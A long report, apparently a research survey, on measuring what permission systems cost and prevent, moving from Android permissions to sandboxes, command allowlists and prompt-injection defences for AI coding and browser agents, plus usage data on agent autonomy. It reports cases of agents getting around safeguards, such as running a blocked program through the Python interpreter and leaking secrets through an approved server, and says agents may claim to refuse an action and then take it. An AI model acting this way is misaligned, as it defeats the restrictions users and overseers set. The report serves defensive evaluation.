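When an app calls a function without the necessary permission, Android usually raises an exception, an error signal that crashes the app unless the developer has written code to handle it. Before Android 6, developers had little reason to write that code, because an installed app had every permission it had asked for. But they did have to handle phones with no location, no signal or no contacts. False data looks like one of these conditions, so the code to handle it already exists. Dropping an app's messages can be more disruptive than giving it false data. Many of the apps that AppFence broke had sent the device number at launch and would not continue without a reply.

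In *Quantifying the Effects of Removing Permissions from Android Applications*, Kennedy, Gustafson and Chen took about 100 random apps for each of seven permissions, removed that permission, and had a program tap through each app. The missing permission crashed 39 of 662 apps (5.9%). Android handled some refusals more gracefully than others. Removing access to contacts crashed 20 of 96 apps, but removing access to the camera or the microphone crashed none, because apps reach that hardware through a system service that, without the permission, behaves as if the phone had no camera or microphone.

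In *revDroid*, Fang, Han and colleagues considered 5.9% a serious underestimate, because a program that taps at random reaches only part of an app's code. They analyzed the code of 248 popular apps without running them and found that 70% contained at least one call that could raise a permission exception the app didn't handle. The 5.9% counts only crashes during a short run, while the 70% includes any app with a fault that a user might one day trigger. How often people lost something they needed is somewhere between the two, but neither method measures it.

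Fang and colleagues ran the same analysis on 132 malware samples and found unhandled calls in only 27%. They believe that malware writers prepare for lost permissions to keep as much of the malicious code running as possible. If that is right, removing permissions breaks legitimate apps more often than malicious ones, and a count of broken apps doesn't measure how many attacks failed.

Android's move to run-time permissions forced developers to deal with refusals, but it brought new faults. In *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) sorted the problems that developers discussed on a programming forum into 11 types. They also searched the records of 415 popular open-source projects and found 199 real cases. Some were oversights, such as never asking for the permission or ignoring the user's answer. Others arose because phone makers had altered Android's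 rules, and 29% came from conflicts between an app and the outside code it used.

The largest group, 48 cases, arose because Google had changed which functions needed which permission. From Android 10, for example, scanning for Bluetooth devices required permission to read the location in the background, and one developer found that an app's scanner worked on every version but that one. Between Android 6 and Android 7 alone, Google made 22 such changes, to functions used by 6,284 apps on the code-hosting site GitHub. Wang and colleagues counted faults that developers reported, so their figures can't show how many users were affected. They do show that fine-grained permissions keep causing problems after they are introduced, because some working apps break each time the platform changes them.

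### Unwanted access

The harm that permissions are supposed to prevent comes in stages. An app may read data the user didn't want it to read, then send that data off the phone, and someone may then use it to harm the user, for instance through fraud. Researchers often report a result about one stage as if it covered all of them.

The best evidence on unwanted access comes from a field test of a permission manager that made real decisions. In *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018) built into Android the kind of context-aware classifier that had reached 96.8% accuracy in simulation. It allowed or refused each request as it came, and after most refusals the app received false data. An app refused access to the microphone, for example, received a recording of whale song. Participants used these phones as their main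 phones for a week and answered up to four questions a day about recent requests. Because of technical faults and other problems, usable data came from 37 of the 62 people who took a phone home.

Participants refused 24% of requests, compared with 60% in the group's earlier study, where refusing had no consequence. For the median participant, ask-on-first-use would have matched 80% of answers, and two-thirds of its errors allowed something the person didn't want. The classifier on the phone matched 90%, halving the errors. The paper's summary reports a 75% reduction in errors, but that figure comes from a second model, which matched about 95%. The researchers trained it on a computer after the study, so no participant used it. Wijesekera and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to how they first trained the phone version, and they expect that they can fix it.

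Even the halving overstates the protection. Most answers were "allow", so a model can become much more accurate by better recognising requests that nobody minds. The researchers also calculated an F-score for refusals, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted refusals that were right with the share of real refusals that the model predicted. Ask-on-first-use scored 0.45, the classifier on the phone 0.50 and the later model 0.51. These are small improvements in predicting refusals, which preventing unwanted access depends on. Most of the phone classifier's remaining errors were unwanted accesses.

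The same test gives some idea of how much usefulness was lost. The manager refused about 10% of all requests, more than 2,000 a day for each person. On 35 of the 37 phones, this led to an average of only three permission errors a day. The other two phones produced 99% of the errors, or roughly 60,000 in a week. Nearly all the errors came from apps trying to read the phone's number and identity. The researchers hadn't supplied fake values for these, because an invented number might belong to someone else's phone.

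That contrast is good evidence that false data prevents crashes, but an app can also fail without crashing. A voice memo that contains whale song instead of the user's voice is useless, yet it raises no error. Participants were also poor at tracing a failure to its cause. When an app crashed, most restarted it, and few thought to open the screen that listed recent refusals. A study that counts only errors, or only complaints, will therefore miss some of the work that a restriction spoils.

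### Data leaving the phone

An app that reads data doesn't necessarily send it anywhere. Before testing their two controls, Hornyack and colleagues used 110 apps that requested many permissions for about five minutes each and tracked what data left the phone. Of the 73 apps with permission to read the location, 45 (62%) sent it out, and 30 of those sent it to advertising or analytics companies. Only seven of the 29 apps with access to contacts sent any, and no app sent calendar entries, text messages or browsing history. Two apps, a comic-strip viewer and a ringtone downloader, sent the user's phone number for no purpose the researchers could identify. The tests were short, so these shares are minimums, but they show that the number of permissions an app holds is a poor guide to what it discloses.

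To find out whether run-time permissions reduced disclosure, researchers would have to repeat this measurement on similar apps before and after Android 6. The nearest substitute is evidence on what developers asked for. *Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2019) reports that developers had three years to adopt the new system. They could move early and get the platform's latest features, or wait and keep better access to user information. Apps that waited didn't have to ask at run time. Users could still withdraw these apps' permissions in the phone's settings, but Wang and colleagues note that doing so could make an app crash.

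Google's app store later began warning developers directly when their app asked for a permission that hardly any apps with similar functions used. The warning quoted by Threatpost sets the threshold at 3% of similar apps and says that unnecessary permissions can make an app less visible in the store. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic et al., 2019) reports that 59% of the apps that received a warning dropped permissions.

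This is a large response, and it protects people who never look at a permission dialog. Some developers might have dropped the permissions anyway, so the warning may not account for the whole 59%. Many apps never transmit the data they can read, so dropping a permission often removes only the opportunity to disclose something. Some apps also obtained protected data without going through the permission system, so users who refused a permission couldn't be sure that their data stayed on the phone. Laboratory tests show that a phone can stop private data from leaving, but it is still unknown how much run-time permissions reduced the data that left people's phones.

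### Fraud

The evidence on harm comes from a different kind of permission. In April 2021, Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires iPhone apps to ask before using the identifier that lets companies track a person across other companies' apps and websites. Tracking is off unless the user agrees, and by March 2022 only 17% of users had agreed. Android phones had no such rule.

In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) used this difference to estimate the effect on fraud. They calculated the share of iPhones among smartphones in each US zip code before the change, then compared trends in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between areas with more and fewer iPhones. An iPhone share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 6.1% fewer complaints after the change. Using the Federal Trade Commission's records of reported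 losses, they estimated the saving at roughly $274 million a year. For comparison, people reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the commission in 2024.

Areas with many iPhones differ from other areas in income and other ways. The comparison works only if complaints would otherwise have followed the same trend in both. Bian and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends before April 2021. They also found that complaints fell in categories that depend on stolen personal data, such as identity theft and account takeovers, while complaints about mortgages and student loans barely changed. A general improvement in richer areas would probably have reduced mortgage and student loan complaints too.

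They also looked for the opposite effect after Congress repealed privacy rules for internet providers in 2017, and found that fraud rose in areas whose providers collected and shared more data. This supports the main result less than it appears to, because the rules had never taken effect, so the repeal didn't change what providers were allowed to do at the time. The repeal could have increased fraud only if providers had been holding back in expectation of the rules.

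The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the study, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, gave a drop of 3.21% for a 10% increase in iPhone users, about half the later estimate. The path from an advertising identifier to a fraudster is also hard to observe. Bian and colleagues found that prices for stolen financial and mobile data rose on illicit markets after the change, which is consistent with a shortage, but they don't consider this evidence definitive.

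This is fairly good evidence that restricting the flow of personal data between companies reduces fraud, but much weaker evidence for permissions in general. App Tracking Transparency shows users a single prompt with a protective default, and 83% of users ended up untracked, so it worked almost like a ban. A study of tracking can't show whether separate permission prompts for contacts, photos and the microphone reduce fraud, stalking or blackmail.

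### What carries over to agents

The design of the AppFence experiment, including its grading of losses by severity, suits agents well. On/off tests of agent sandboxes follow the same basic plan but need more repetition, because an agent may take a different route through the same task on every run. Even with scripted taps, Hornyack and colleagues had to run every configuration at least twice because apps didn't behave identically each time.

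The stages of harm also apply to agents. A permission checker's miss rate corresponds to unwanted access, and an attack success rate based on whether a private key reached the attacker's server corresponds to data leaving the phone. Neither measures injury, and the phone research suggests that evidence of injury will come late and from unusual sources, such as complaint records.

The permissions themselves are harder to transfer to agents. A phone guards a short, fixed list of resources against a program that is already written. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an analyst can read an app's code and check whether it needs a permission for what it claims to do. An agent has no such code to check in advance, because the model works out the steps as it goes. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The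 agent should be able to open that page and write in the comment box, and do nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. The harness could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions from scratch, which is safe but loses useful context. Or it could extend the old permissions, but the memory would still contain text from web pages, some of which may be hostile.

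Android also has a natural place to enforce permissions. An app has to request contacts through a system service, so the request itself identifies the data involved. A browser agent may produce only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a research system that instead enforces its rules on the messages the browser sends to the website, which differ between those two actions. But the website's developers have to supply information about what the messages mean. Google could build enforcement into Android once for every app, whereas for agents somebody has to build it for each kind of tool.

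Michael and Roesner add that people need different rules for the same action. A rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would get in the way of someone who books through a small specialist agency, and would be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. A phone-style menu with a few fixed choices can't express these preferences. Six of the 21 research systems they reviewed therefore let users write their rules in ordinary language, which is easier for users, but the system can more easily misread what they want.

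False data worked better than a refusal for phone apps, but the reverse may be true for agents. An app that gets an empty address book displays an empty list, and the user can see that something is wrong. An agent that gets one might report that a client doesn't exist, or create a duplicate record, and the mistake becomes part of the finished work. A plain refusal probably disrupts an agent less than it disrupted an old Android app, because the model can read the error message and try another way. The user might have refused that too, so an evaluator who credits an agent for recovering from a block has to check how it recovered.

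## Measuring what a sandbox costs in completed work

An evaluator can measure how much useful work a sandbox prevents by running the same tasks with the sandbox on and off and comparing what the agent finishes. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* for nine security settings in six coding harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, with 2,500 trials across 23 tasks. None of the ten earlier coding-agent benchmarks in their comparison had switched a harness's own settings on and off.

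### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first fixes the tasks, the model and the harness. Zhu and colleagues used GLM-5.2 throughout, recorded the exact version of each harness, and started every trial in a fresh container so that nothing carried over between trials. Each task came with a written instruction, and every check of legitimate work had to correspond to something in that instruction, so that agents would not lose marks for leaving out work nobody had requested.

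The next step is to switch one restriction on and off while keeping everything else the same. For network isolation in Codex, that means changing the network setting but not the file limits or approval policy. The evaluator also needs to know whether the harness has the restriction and whether it is on by default, which can be hard to establish. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 40 coding harnesses for ten security mechanisms. Three language models and two researchers independently rated all 400 combinations, using documentation and any available source code. The raters confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 combinations, and in 109 of those the user had to turn it on. The evidence was insufficient or contradictory for 112 combinations, which included 53% of those for closed-source products and 16% of those for open-source ones. Anyone testing a closed-source product should therefore start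 by having the agent attempt something the restriction forbids, to confirm that it is active.

A broken test can look like strong containment, as Jing found in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026). Some of the study's attack commands never reached the agent at first, and the scoring counted words in the agent's ordinary prose as refusals. A programming error also made two branches of the security software fail every time, and because the software treated any error as a denial, it seemed stricter than it was.

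After each run, the evaluator uses programs that inspect files, databases and server records to check the legitimate work and the attack's effects separately. An agent's own account isn't reliable enough, since an agent can say it won't do something and then do it anyway. The checks have to be separate because an attack can succeed in the same run in which the agent completes its legitimate work. In one trial, Qwen Code passed all six checks of its legitimate work, but all three of the attacker's intended effects also occurred.

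The choice of check can determine whether an evaluation detects the work a sandbox prevents. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave an agent small jobs in a code repository, some of which ended with an upload. In a sandbox with no network access, the agent passed every check of the files on disk. The failures appeared only when Singh and Srinivasa also required a record of the upload on the receiving server. Under that check, the agent succeeded in six of eight runs in a pilot and 12 of 24 in a larger set. Checks for attacks can also give wrong results. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that booked the hotel the user wanted and then quoted reviews that mentioned a rival. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the rival's name appeared in the answer.

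The evaluator also has to repeat every run, because models don't behave the same way each time. Jing asked three models to judge the same cases five times each, at the setting meant to make their output most repeatable. The five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times.

The last step is to sort the lost work by cause. Without it, nobody can tell whether the result applies to other tasks.

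### What network isolation stopped

Zhu and colleagues tested network isolation on two tasks. The agent repaired a project's list of dependencies in one and a summary from the project's automated build in the other. Together the tasks had 11 utility checks, which measured legitimate work, and four attack checks, which measured attack effects. Six harnesses each ran both tasks ten times per setting, giving 660 utility checks and 240 attack checks in each.

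| Checks passed | Isolation off | Isolation on |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate work on local code | 437/480 (91.0%) | 436/480 (90.8%) |
| Legitimate work that needs the network | 163/180 (90.6%) | 2/180 (1.1%) |
| All legitimate work (utility) | 600/660 (90.9%) | 438/660 (66.4%) |
| Attack effects | 137/240 (57.1%) | 2/240 (0.8%) |

Isolation prevented nearly all the attack effects, but utility fell by 24.5 percentage points. Of the 162 lost passes, 161 were on checks that needed the network, which leaves one on checks of local code. In one trial that Zhu and colleagues examined, Claude Code couldn't reach the package registry, so it couldn't install the dependency. The attack relied on the same installation, so it failed too. All four checks of the local code passed.

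The size of the loss therefore depends mostly on the choice of tasks. Three of the 11 checks (27%) needed the network, and under isolation the agents failed almost all of them. If only 5% of a team's checks needed the network, the same isolation would lower its pass rate by about 4.5 points. If all of them did, the drop would be about 90 points. Zhu and colleagues had to pick tasks that use the network, since isolation has no effect on tasks that don't, but this makes the average a poor estimate for everyday work. The separate results for local and network checks are more useful because other people can apply them to their own mix of tasks.

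An exception for the package registry would presumably recover much of the lost work, but exceptions can let attacks back in. Singh and Srinivasa tested a sandbox whose host computer forwarded requests to an approved server. The agent could complete its uploads, but it also sent secrets to the same server, because the rule covered only the destination. After they added a check of each request's contents, all the legitimate uploads still went through, but so did two of the attacks in the larger set.

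### How other restrictions compare

Each row of the next table comes from different tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the restrictions. In the last row, "on" means a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed the agent's permission requests, and "off" means the harness approved everything automatically.

| Restriction | Utility, off | Utility, on | Attack success, off | Attack success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
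| Network isolation | 90.9% | 66.4% | 57.1% | 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% | 35.8% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Command allowlist | 99.2% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| Command denylist | 94.6% | 99.8% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| Limits on file paths | 81.6% | 81.9% | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Review of permission requests | 95.4% | 77.1% | 95.6% | 29.2% |

Read-only mode reduced completed work the most and had the least to prevent. The agents lost 367 passes, 347 of them on checks that required lasting changes to files or data. Few people would choose read-only mode for such tasks, so the 34-point loss mainly reflects the harness blocking writes that the tasks required. A fairer test would measure whether the mode hinders tasks that ask only for analysis.

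A command allowlist, which permits only the commands it names, reduced utility by just 1.5 points and halved attack success. Some forbidden programs still ran. In one trial, Qwen Code's harness blocked a program, but the agent then ran it through the Python interpreter, which the list allowed. In another trial of the same task, the agent finished all the legitimate work without running the program, so the gap in the list had not benefited the user.

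A command denylist forbids the commands it names and permits everything else. Turning it on raised utility by 5.2 points because it blocked some attacks that would have spoiled the work the user had asked for. Of the 29 additional passes, 15 came from reports that had failed without the denylist because they contained a copied signing key. Every trial included an attack, so the test measures utility only for an agent under attack. In ordinary work there are no attacks to block, so a denylist can only lower utility or leave it unchanged. To measure both effects, an evaluator needs four sets of runs, with the restriction on and off and with attacks present and absent.

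The denylist result also depends on one of the two tasks. In the other, none of the attacker's intended effects occurred under either setting, but its checks still count in the total. In the task where attacks worked, the denylist lowered attack success from 83% to 2.5%, a much larger drop than the table shows.

Averages over harnesses can be equally misleading. When Zhu and colleagues limited which file paths an agent could use, attack success fell from 95.0% to 46.9% on average, but no single harness was close to 46.9%. Attack success fell to zero in Codex and in gptme, an open-source harness. It stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and barely changed in Qwen Code.

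The same model reviewed permission requests in every harness, but the effects on attack success and utility varied. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding harness, review cut attack success from 100% to 3.3% and lowered utility by only 2.3 points. In Qwen Code, it cut attack success from 90% to zero but lowered utility by 44.6 points. In Codex, 81.7% of attack checks were still positive under review. The harness determines which actions need permission and what happens after a refusal, and these rules probably matter as much here as the reviewer's judgement. None of these figures measures human review.

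A harness can also block every attack by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested a setting that marks a project as untrusted and so limits which of its instructions and programs the harness will load. Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 trials with this setting, so its attack success rate fell from 73.3% to zero and its utility from 100% to zero. The other four harnesses kept all their utility, and their attack success rate fell from 75.8% to 50.4%. Gemini CLI would have ranked best of the five on attack results alone.

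### Many runs of few tasks

The network result comes from 1,320 utility checks on only two tasks, which showed losses of 22.0 and 26.7 points. Treating the checks as independent gives the overall 24.5-point loss a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. If the task is the unit of analysis, the margin grows to about 30 points, and the result is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of more than 50 points. Even that calculation assumes that the two tasks are a random sample of the work people give to agents, which they aren't.

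Repeated runs reduce the noise from the model's own variation, but they can't show how the restriction affects other tasks, because ten runs of a dependency repair all need the same registry. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) accounts for this by running 16 banking tasks three times each and calculating the margin of error from the 16 task averages. One agent completed 66.7% of its 48 runs, plus or minus 23.4 points. Treating the 48 runs as independent would have given a margin of about 13 points.

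When a test reuses tasks, a single incident can also cause a large percentage change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of approved payees on 20 cases, each pairing a banking task with an attack. Utility fell from 100% to 80% because the list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. One payment can account for 20 points only if the same task appears in several cases, so the result is weak evidence of how often people pay someone new.

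### Stricter designs on AgentDojo

The restrictions discussed so far are settings in ordinary harnesses. Researchers have also redesigned the agent itself so that hostile text is less likely to steer it. They mostly test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. AgentDojo runs the tasks both with and without attacks, so researchers can measure how much a design reduces task completion when there is no attack.

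*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, one of the strictest designs. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted data but can't call any tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. If text in a web page changes the recipient of a payment, the policy can block the payment because the new recipient came from an untrusted source.

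Progent keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks the name and arguments of every tool call against fixed rules. AgentSys, which Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present in *AGENTSYS*, passes each tool's output to a short-lived worker agent that returns only the fields the main agent requested in advance, so the main agent never reads the raw text. Wen and colleagues ran all three designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

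| Design | Utility, no attack | Utility, under attack | Attack success | Tokens (millions) | Utility × security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% | 0.82 | 44.06 |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 33.39% | 0.00% | 6.09 | 29.97 |
| Progent | 63.42% | 47.04% | 7.17% | 2.60 | 58.87 |
| AgentSys | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% | 3.25 | 63.86 |

Without attacks, CaMeL reduced utility by about 34 points. Under attack, the reduction was only 15 points, because attacks also disrupted the undefended agent's work. Measuring utility only under attack would have missed more than half of the reduction that occurs without attacks.

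Papers also define "utility under attack" differently. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) counts a task only if the agent completes it without any of the attack's side effects. Singh and Srinivasa count a completed task even if the attack also succeeded, so the same log could produce two different figures.

The small gain in utility for AgentSys comes from how Wen and colleagues averaged the results. They gave AgentDojo's four suites equal weight, although the banking suite has 16 tasks and the office suite has 40. Multiplying each suite's percentage by its number of tasks gives 66 completed tasks for the undefended agent and 64 for AgentSys. The difference is too small to matter either way, but the recount removes the support for the claim that AgentSys improves on an undefended agent with this model.

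The effect of AgentSys on utility also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it raised average utility from 70.9% to 76.7% and cut attack success from 51.7% to 2.5%. With GPT-5.1, it lowered utility from 84.8% to 74.9%, and attack success was only 3.8% without it, which left little room to improve security. Zhu and colleagues tested a single model, so their results may not hold for others either. Restrictions may add even less protection to newer models. The two models in the *aiAuthZ* test, both current in 2026, resisted every attack without the payee list, so the list reduced completed work with no measurable benefit. But the models still attempted seven actions that would have helped the attacker, and the list blocked them all, so the zero attack success rate doesn't prove that the list was useless.

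A simple filter can reduce utility more than a redesign. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that halts the agent whenever it flags a possible injection. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the detector lowered average utility from 83.8% to 36.6%. Their own design, AgentSandbox, gives each task to a temporary agent that receives only the personal data it needs. AgentSandbox kept utility at 82.0%, and on average 4.3% of attacks succeeded.

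### Why CaMeL scores 77% in one test and 30% in another

According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL scored 77% utility on AgentDojo in its own evaluation, against 84% for an undefended agent. Wen and colleagues tested it with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, and measured 30% against 64%. The lower undefended score explains only part of CaMeL's drop. If CaMeL had kept the same proportion of the undefended agent's successes as in its own evaluation, it would have reached about 58%.

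A small model probably has more trouble with CaMeL than with an ordinary agent. An ordinary agent can look at each result before choosing its next step, but CaMeL's planning model has to write a whole program in advance, including the code that extracts values from results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives another possible reason. To write that code, the model must know the format in which each tool returns its data, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include it. Both the original CaMeL evaluation and the tests in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* added the formats. A team that doesn't add them will measure lower utility. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL's released code completed 29 of 97 tasks, almost the same as Wen and colleagues' result, while Progent completed 59 in the same test.

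The policy also greatly affects how many tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports results for CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on, so a small model can't be the only reason for a low score. Some of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which a strict policy forbids because the file is untrusted.

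With the policy checks off, only one of 240 completed attack runs succeeded, so the checks had very few attacks left to stop. About two-thirds of the attacks needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to defeat them. On this benchmark, the policy lowered utility by 29 points and made almost no difference to security. It may still be useful, since it applies to attacks that the benchmark doesn't include and doesn't depend on the model recognising them, but the benchmark can't measure that benefit.

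*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) isolates the effect of policy more cleanly by using the same software to enforce two policies on AgentDojo, one based on where data came from and a stricter one based on labels for trust and secrecy. Both kept attack success below 1%. Utility without attacks was 62.5% under the first policy and 33.2% under the second. A simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results had 83.7% utility when used alone. Changing only the policy can therefore cut a design's utility almost in half, and CaMeL's utility means little unless it is reported with the policy, model and tool descriptions used.

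### What a combined score hides

The last column of the AgentDojo table shows what Wen and colleagues call defence quality, which is utility without attacks multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. The undefended agent scores 44.06 and CaMeL scores 29.97, so the undefended agent ranks higher even though 31% of attacks on it succeed. That ranking may be reasonable for an agent that can only look up flight times, but not for one with access to a bank account.

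Two very different agents can get the same score, even though almost everyone would have a preference between them. An agent that completes 44% of its tasks and stops every attack scores 44, and so does one that completes 88% of its tasks and stops half of the attacks.

Multiplying utility by security also gives security a weight that nobody chose. For the undefended agent, one more percentage point of utility adds 0.69 to the score, and stopping one more percentage point of attacks adds 0.64, so the two count almost equally. For CaMeL, a point of utility adds 1.00 and a point of security adds 0.30. The penalty for a successful attack therefore depends on how many tasks the agent completes, when it should depend on how much damage the attack does. The score also ignores how often attacks occur, whereas a break-even calculation requires an explicit attack rate.

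Some defences can be judged without deciding how much utility a gain in security is worth. In the same tests, a defence called Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, had lower utility (59.85%) and a higher attack success rate (35.22%) than no defence, so those figures give no reason to choose it. For other defences, an evaluator should publish utility and attack success separately, along with the resources each defence uses. CaMeL, for example, used more than seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 274 papers, found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens, and that the field lacks comparable measures beyond attack success.

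### Predicting what a sandbox will stop

Running hundreds of attacks against a real sandbox is slow and can be dangerous. An evaluator can instead write down the sandbox's rules and predict from them which attacks it would stop. Jing did both, so the prediction can be checked against the results of the real attacks.

The system in the study applies separation of duties, the principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive action. One component drafts the agent's action, another approves or denies it, a third carries it out, and a fourth audits the record. Without a sandbox, the system let through 30.8% of 117 attacks. Jing modeled the sandbox and predicted that adding one would reduce this to 7.7%. Jing then ran 94 attack commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable test of it, five (7.6%) had an effect.

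The two nearly equal percentages cover different sets of attacks. For the same 66 commands, the model predicted 3.0%, less than half the measured rate. Across all 94 commands, it predicted that five would have an effect, but five different ones did. Predictions matched results for 89.4% of commands, mostly because the great majority were predicted to have no effect and had none. Predicting that the sandbox would stop every command would have been right 94.7% of the time.

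An especially important error was the model's assumption that a sandbox that blocks writes to a location also blocks deletions there. The real sandbox blocked writes everywhere outside the project folder, but it blocked deletions outside it only on the same disk volume. One command deleted a file on another volume, and the sandbox did not report it.

The model also overestimated how much legitimate work the sandbox would block. It predicted 11 of 54 ordinary tasks (20.4%), but Jing checked each one and found that five were read-only operations that the real sandbox allows, leaving six (11.1%). In those six, the approving component allowed the action and the sandbox then refused it, because only the approving component treated the temporary folder as permitted. Making the two boundaries agree might recover some of that work without weakening either layer.

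Jing's on/off test gives the most direct evidence of what the sandbox contributed. The sandbox stopped 45 of 88 attack commands that ran when it was removed, and no command that ran with the sandbox was stopped without it. On the first attempt at running the commands without the sandbox, two reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing had to restore. Evaluators should run this half of the test on a machine that holds nothing of value.

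## Measuring autonomy and interruption in live use

An on/off test measures a restriction's effect under tasks and settings that the evaluator has fixed. In live use, people decide which work to give an agent, which protections to leave on and when to step in. A product's usage records show those decisions but rarely show how the same task would have gone under a different design.

Benchmarks can also make agents look more autonomous than they are in practice. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only about one in a thousand stretches of work in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic concludes that users grant less autonomy than the models can handle. These figures can't show how much less,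 because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent ran.

### What to count

A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and next stopping. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone usually reviews before it becomes part of the project's main code.

| Measure | How to count it | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per session | Permission prompts ÷ sessions | Session length, broad allow rules |
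| Working time between interruptions | Agent's running time ÷ stops that need a person | Model speed, idle waiting |
| Automatic-approval share | Sessions in which no action needs the user's approval ÷ all sessions | The product's default |
| User interruption rate | Turns the user cuts short ÷ all turns | Task difficulty, whether anyone is watching |
| Finished output | Merged pull requests per developer per month | Size of each change, reviewers' standards |

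Working time is the hardest of these to define. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses telemetry from outside Anthropic, puts the 99.9th percentile of working time in Claude Code at 94 minutes, including idle time. In some of the longest runs, agents waited hours for an automated build or checked something every ten minutes. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) adds up the running time of all of a person's Codex agents. By that count, the median OpenAI employee ran 2.5 hours of agent work a day, and employees at the 99th percentile ran 71 hours. Someone supervising several agents at once may face several times as many prompts, even if the number per session stays the same.

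### Experience, automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's February study found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic argues that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were probably also gaining trust and setting more ambitious tasks.

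The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The influx of new users could explain this even if nobody became more cautious. If newcomers doubled the number of turns and never ran long ones, the 99.9th percentile would fall to what had been the 99.8th.

The study also compared users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

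Anthropic interprets these two increases as a move from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing the prompt, because the agent is already waiting, but a user with automatic approval has to interrupt. Interruptions can therefore become more common without users trusting the agent less.

This change of method probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose interruption rates under each method stayed constant, and turns were divided between the methods in the same proportion as sessions. For a move from 20% to 40% automatic approval to raise interruptions from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of automatically approved turns and only 1% of the others, a very large difference. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks or notice mistakes more quickly, as Anthropic suggests.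 Reporting interruption rates separately for each method would help settle the question.

The experience curves also compare different people. They cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. To show that experience changes behaviour, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and account for those who stop using the product.

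The number of interruptions is a poor measure of prevented harm, and a higher rate can mean either better supervision or a worse agent. In Anthropic's classification, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases, users had received enough help to continue on their own. At Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

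Users also object after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected after about 46% of prompts, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Correcting a finished turn works well for bad code, which the developer can discard, but it is too late for a deleted database. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that supervision by interruption requires people with the skill and attention to notice when an agent is going off track, and that it is likely to work much less well when they run several agents.

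### How sandboxes and checkers affect interruptions

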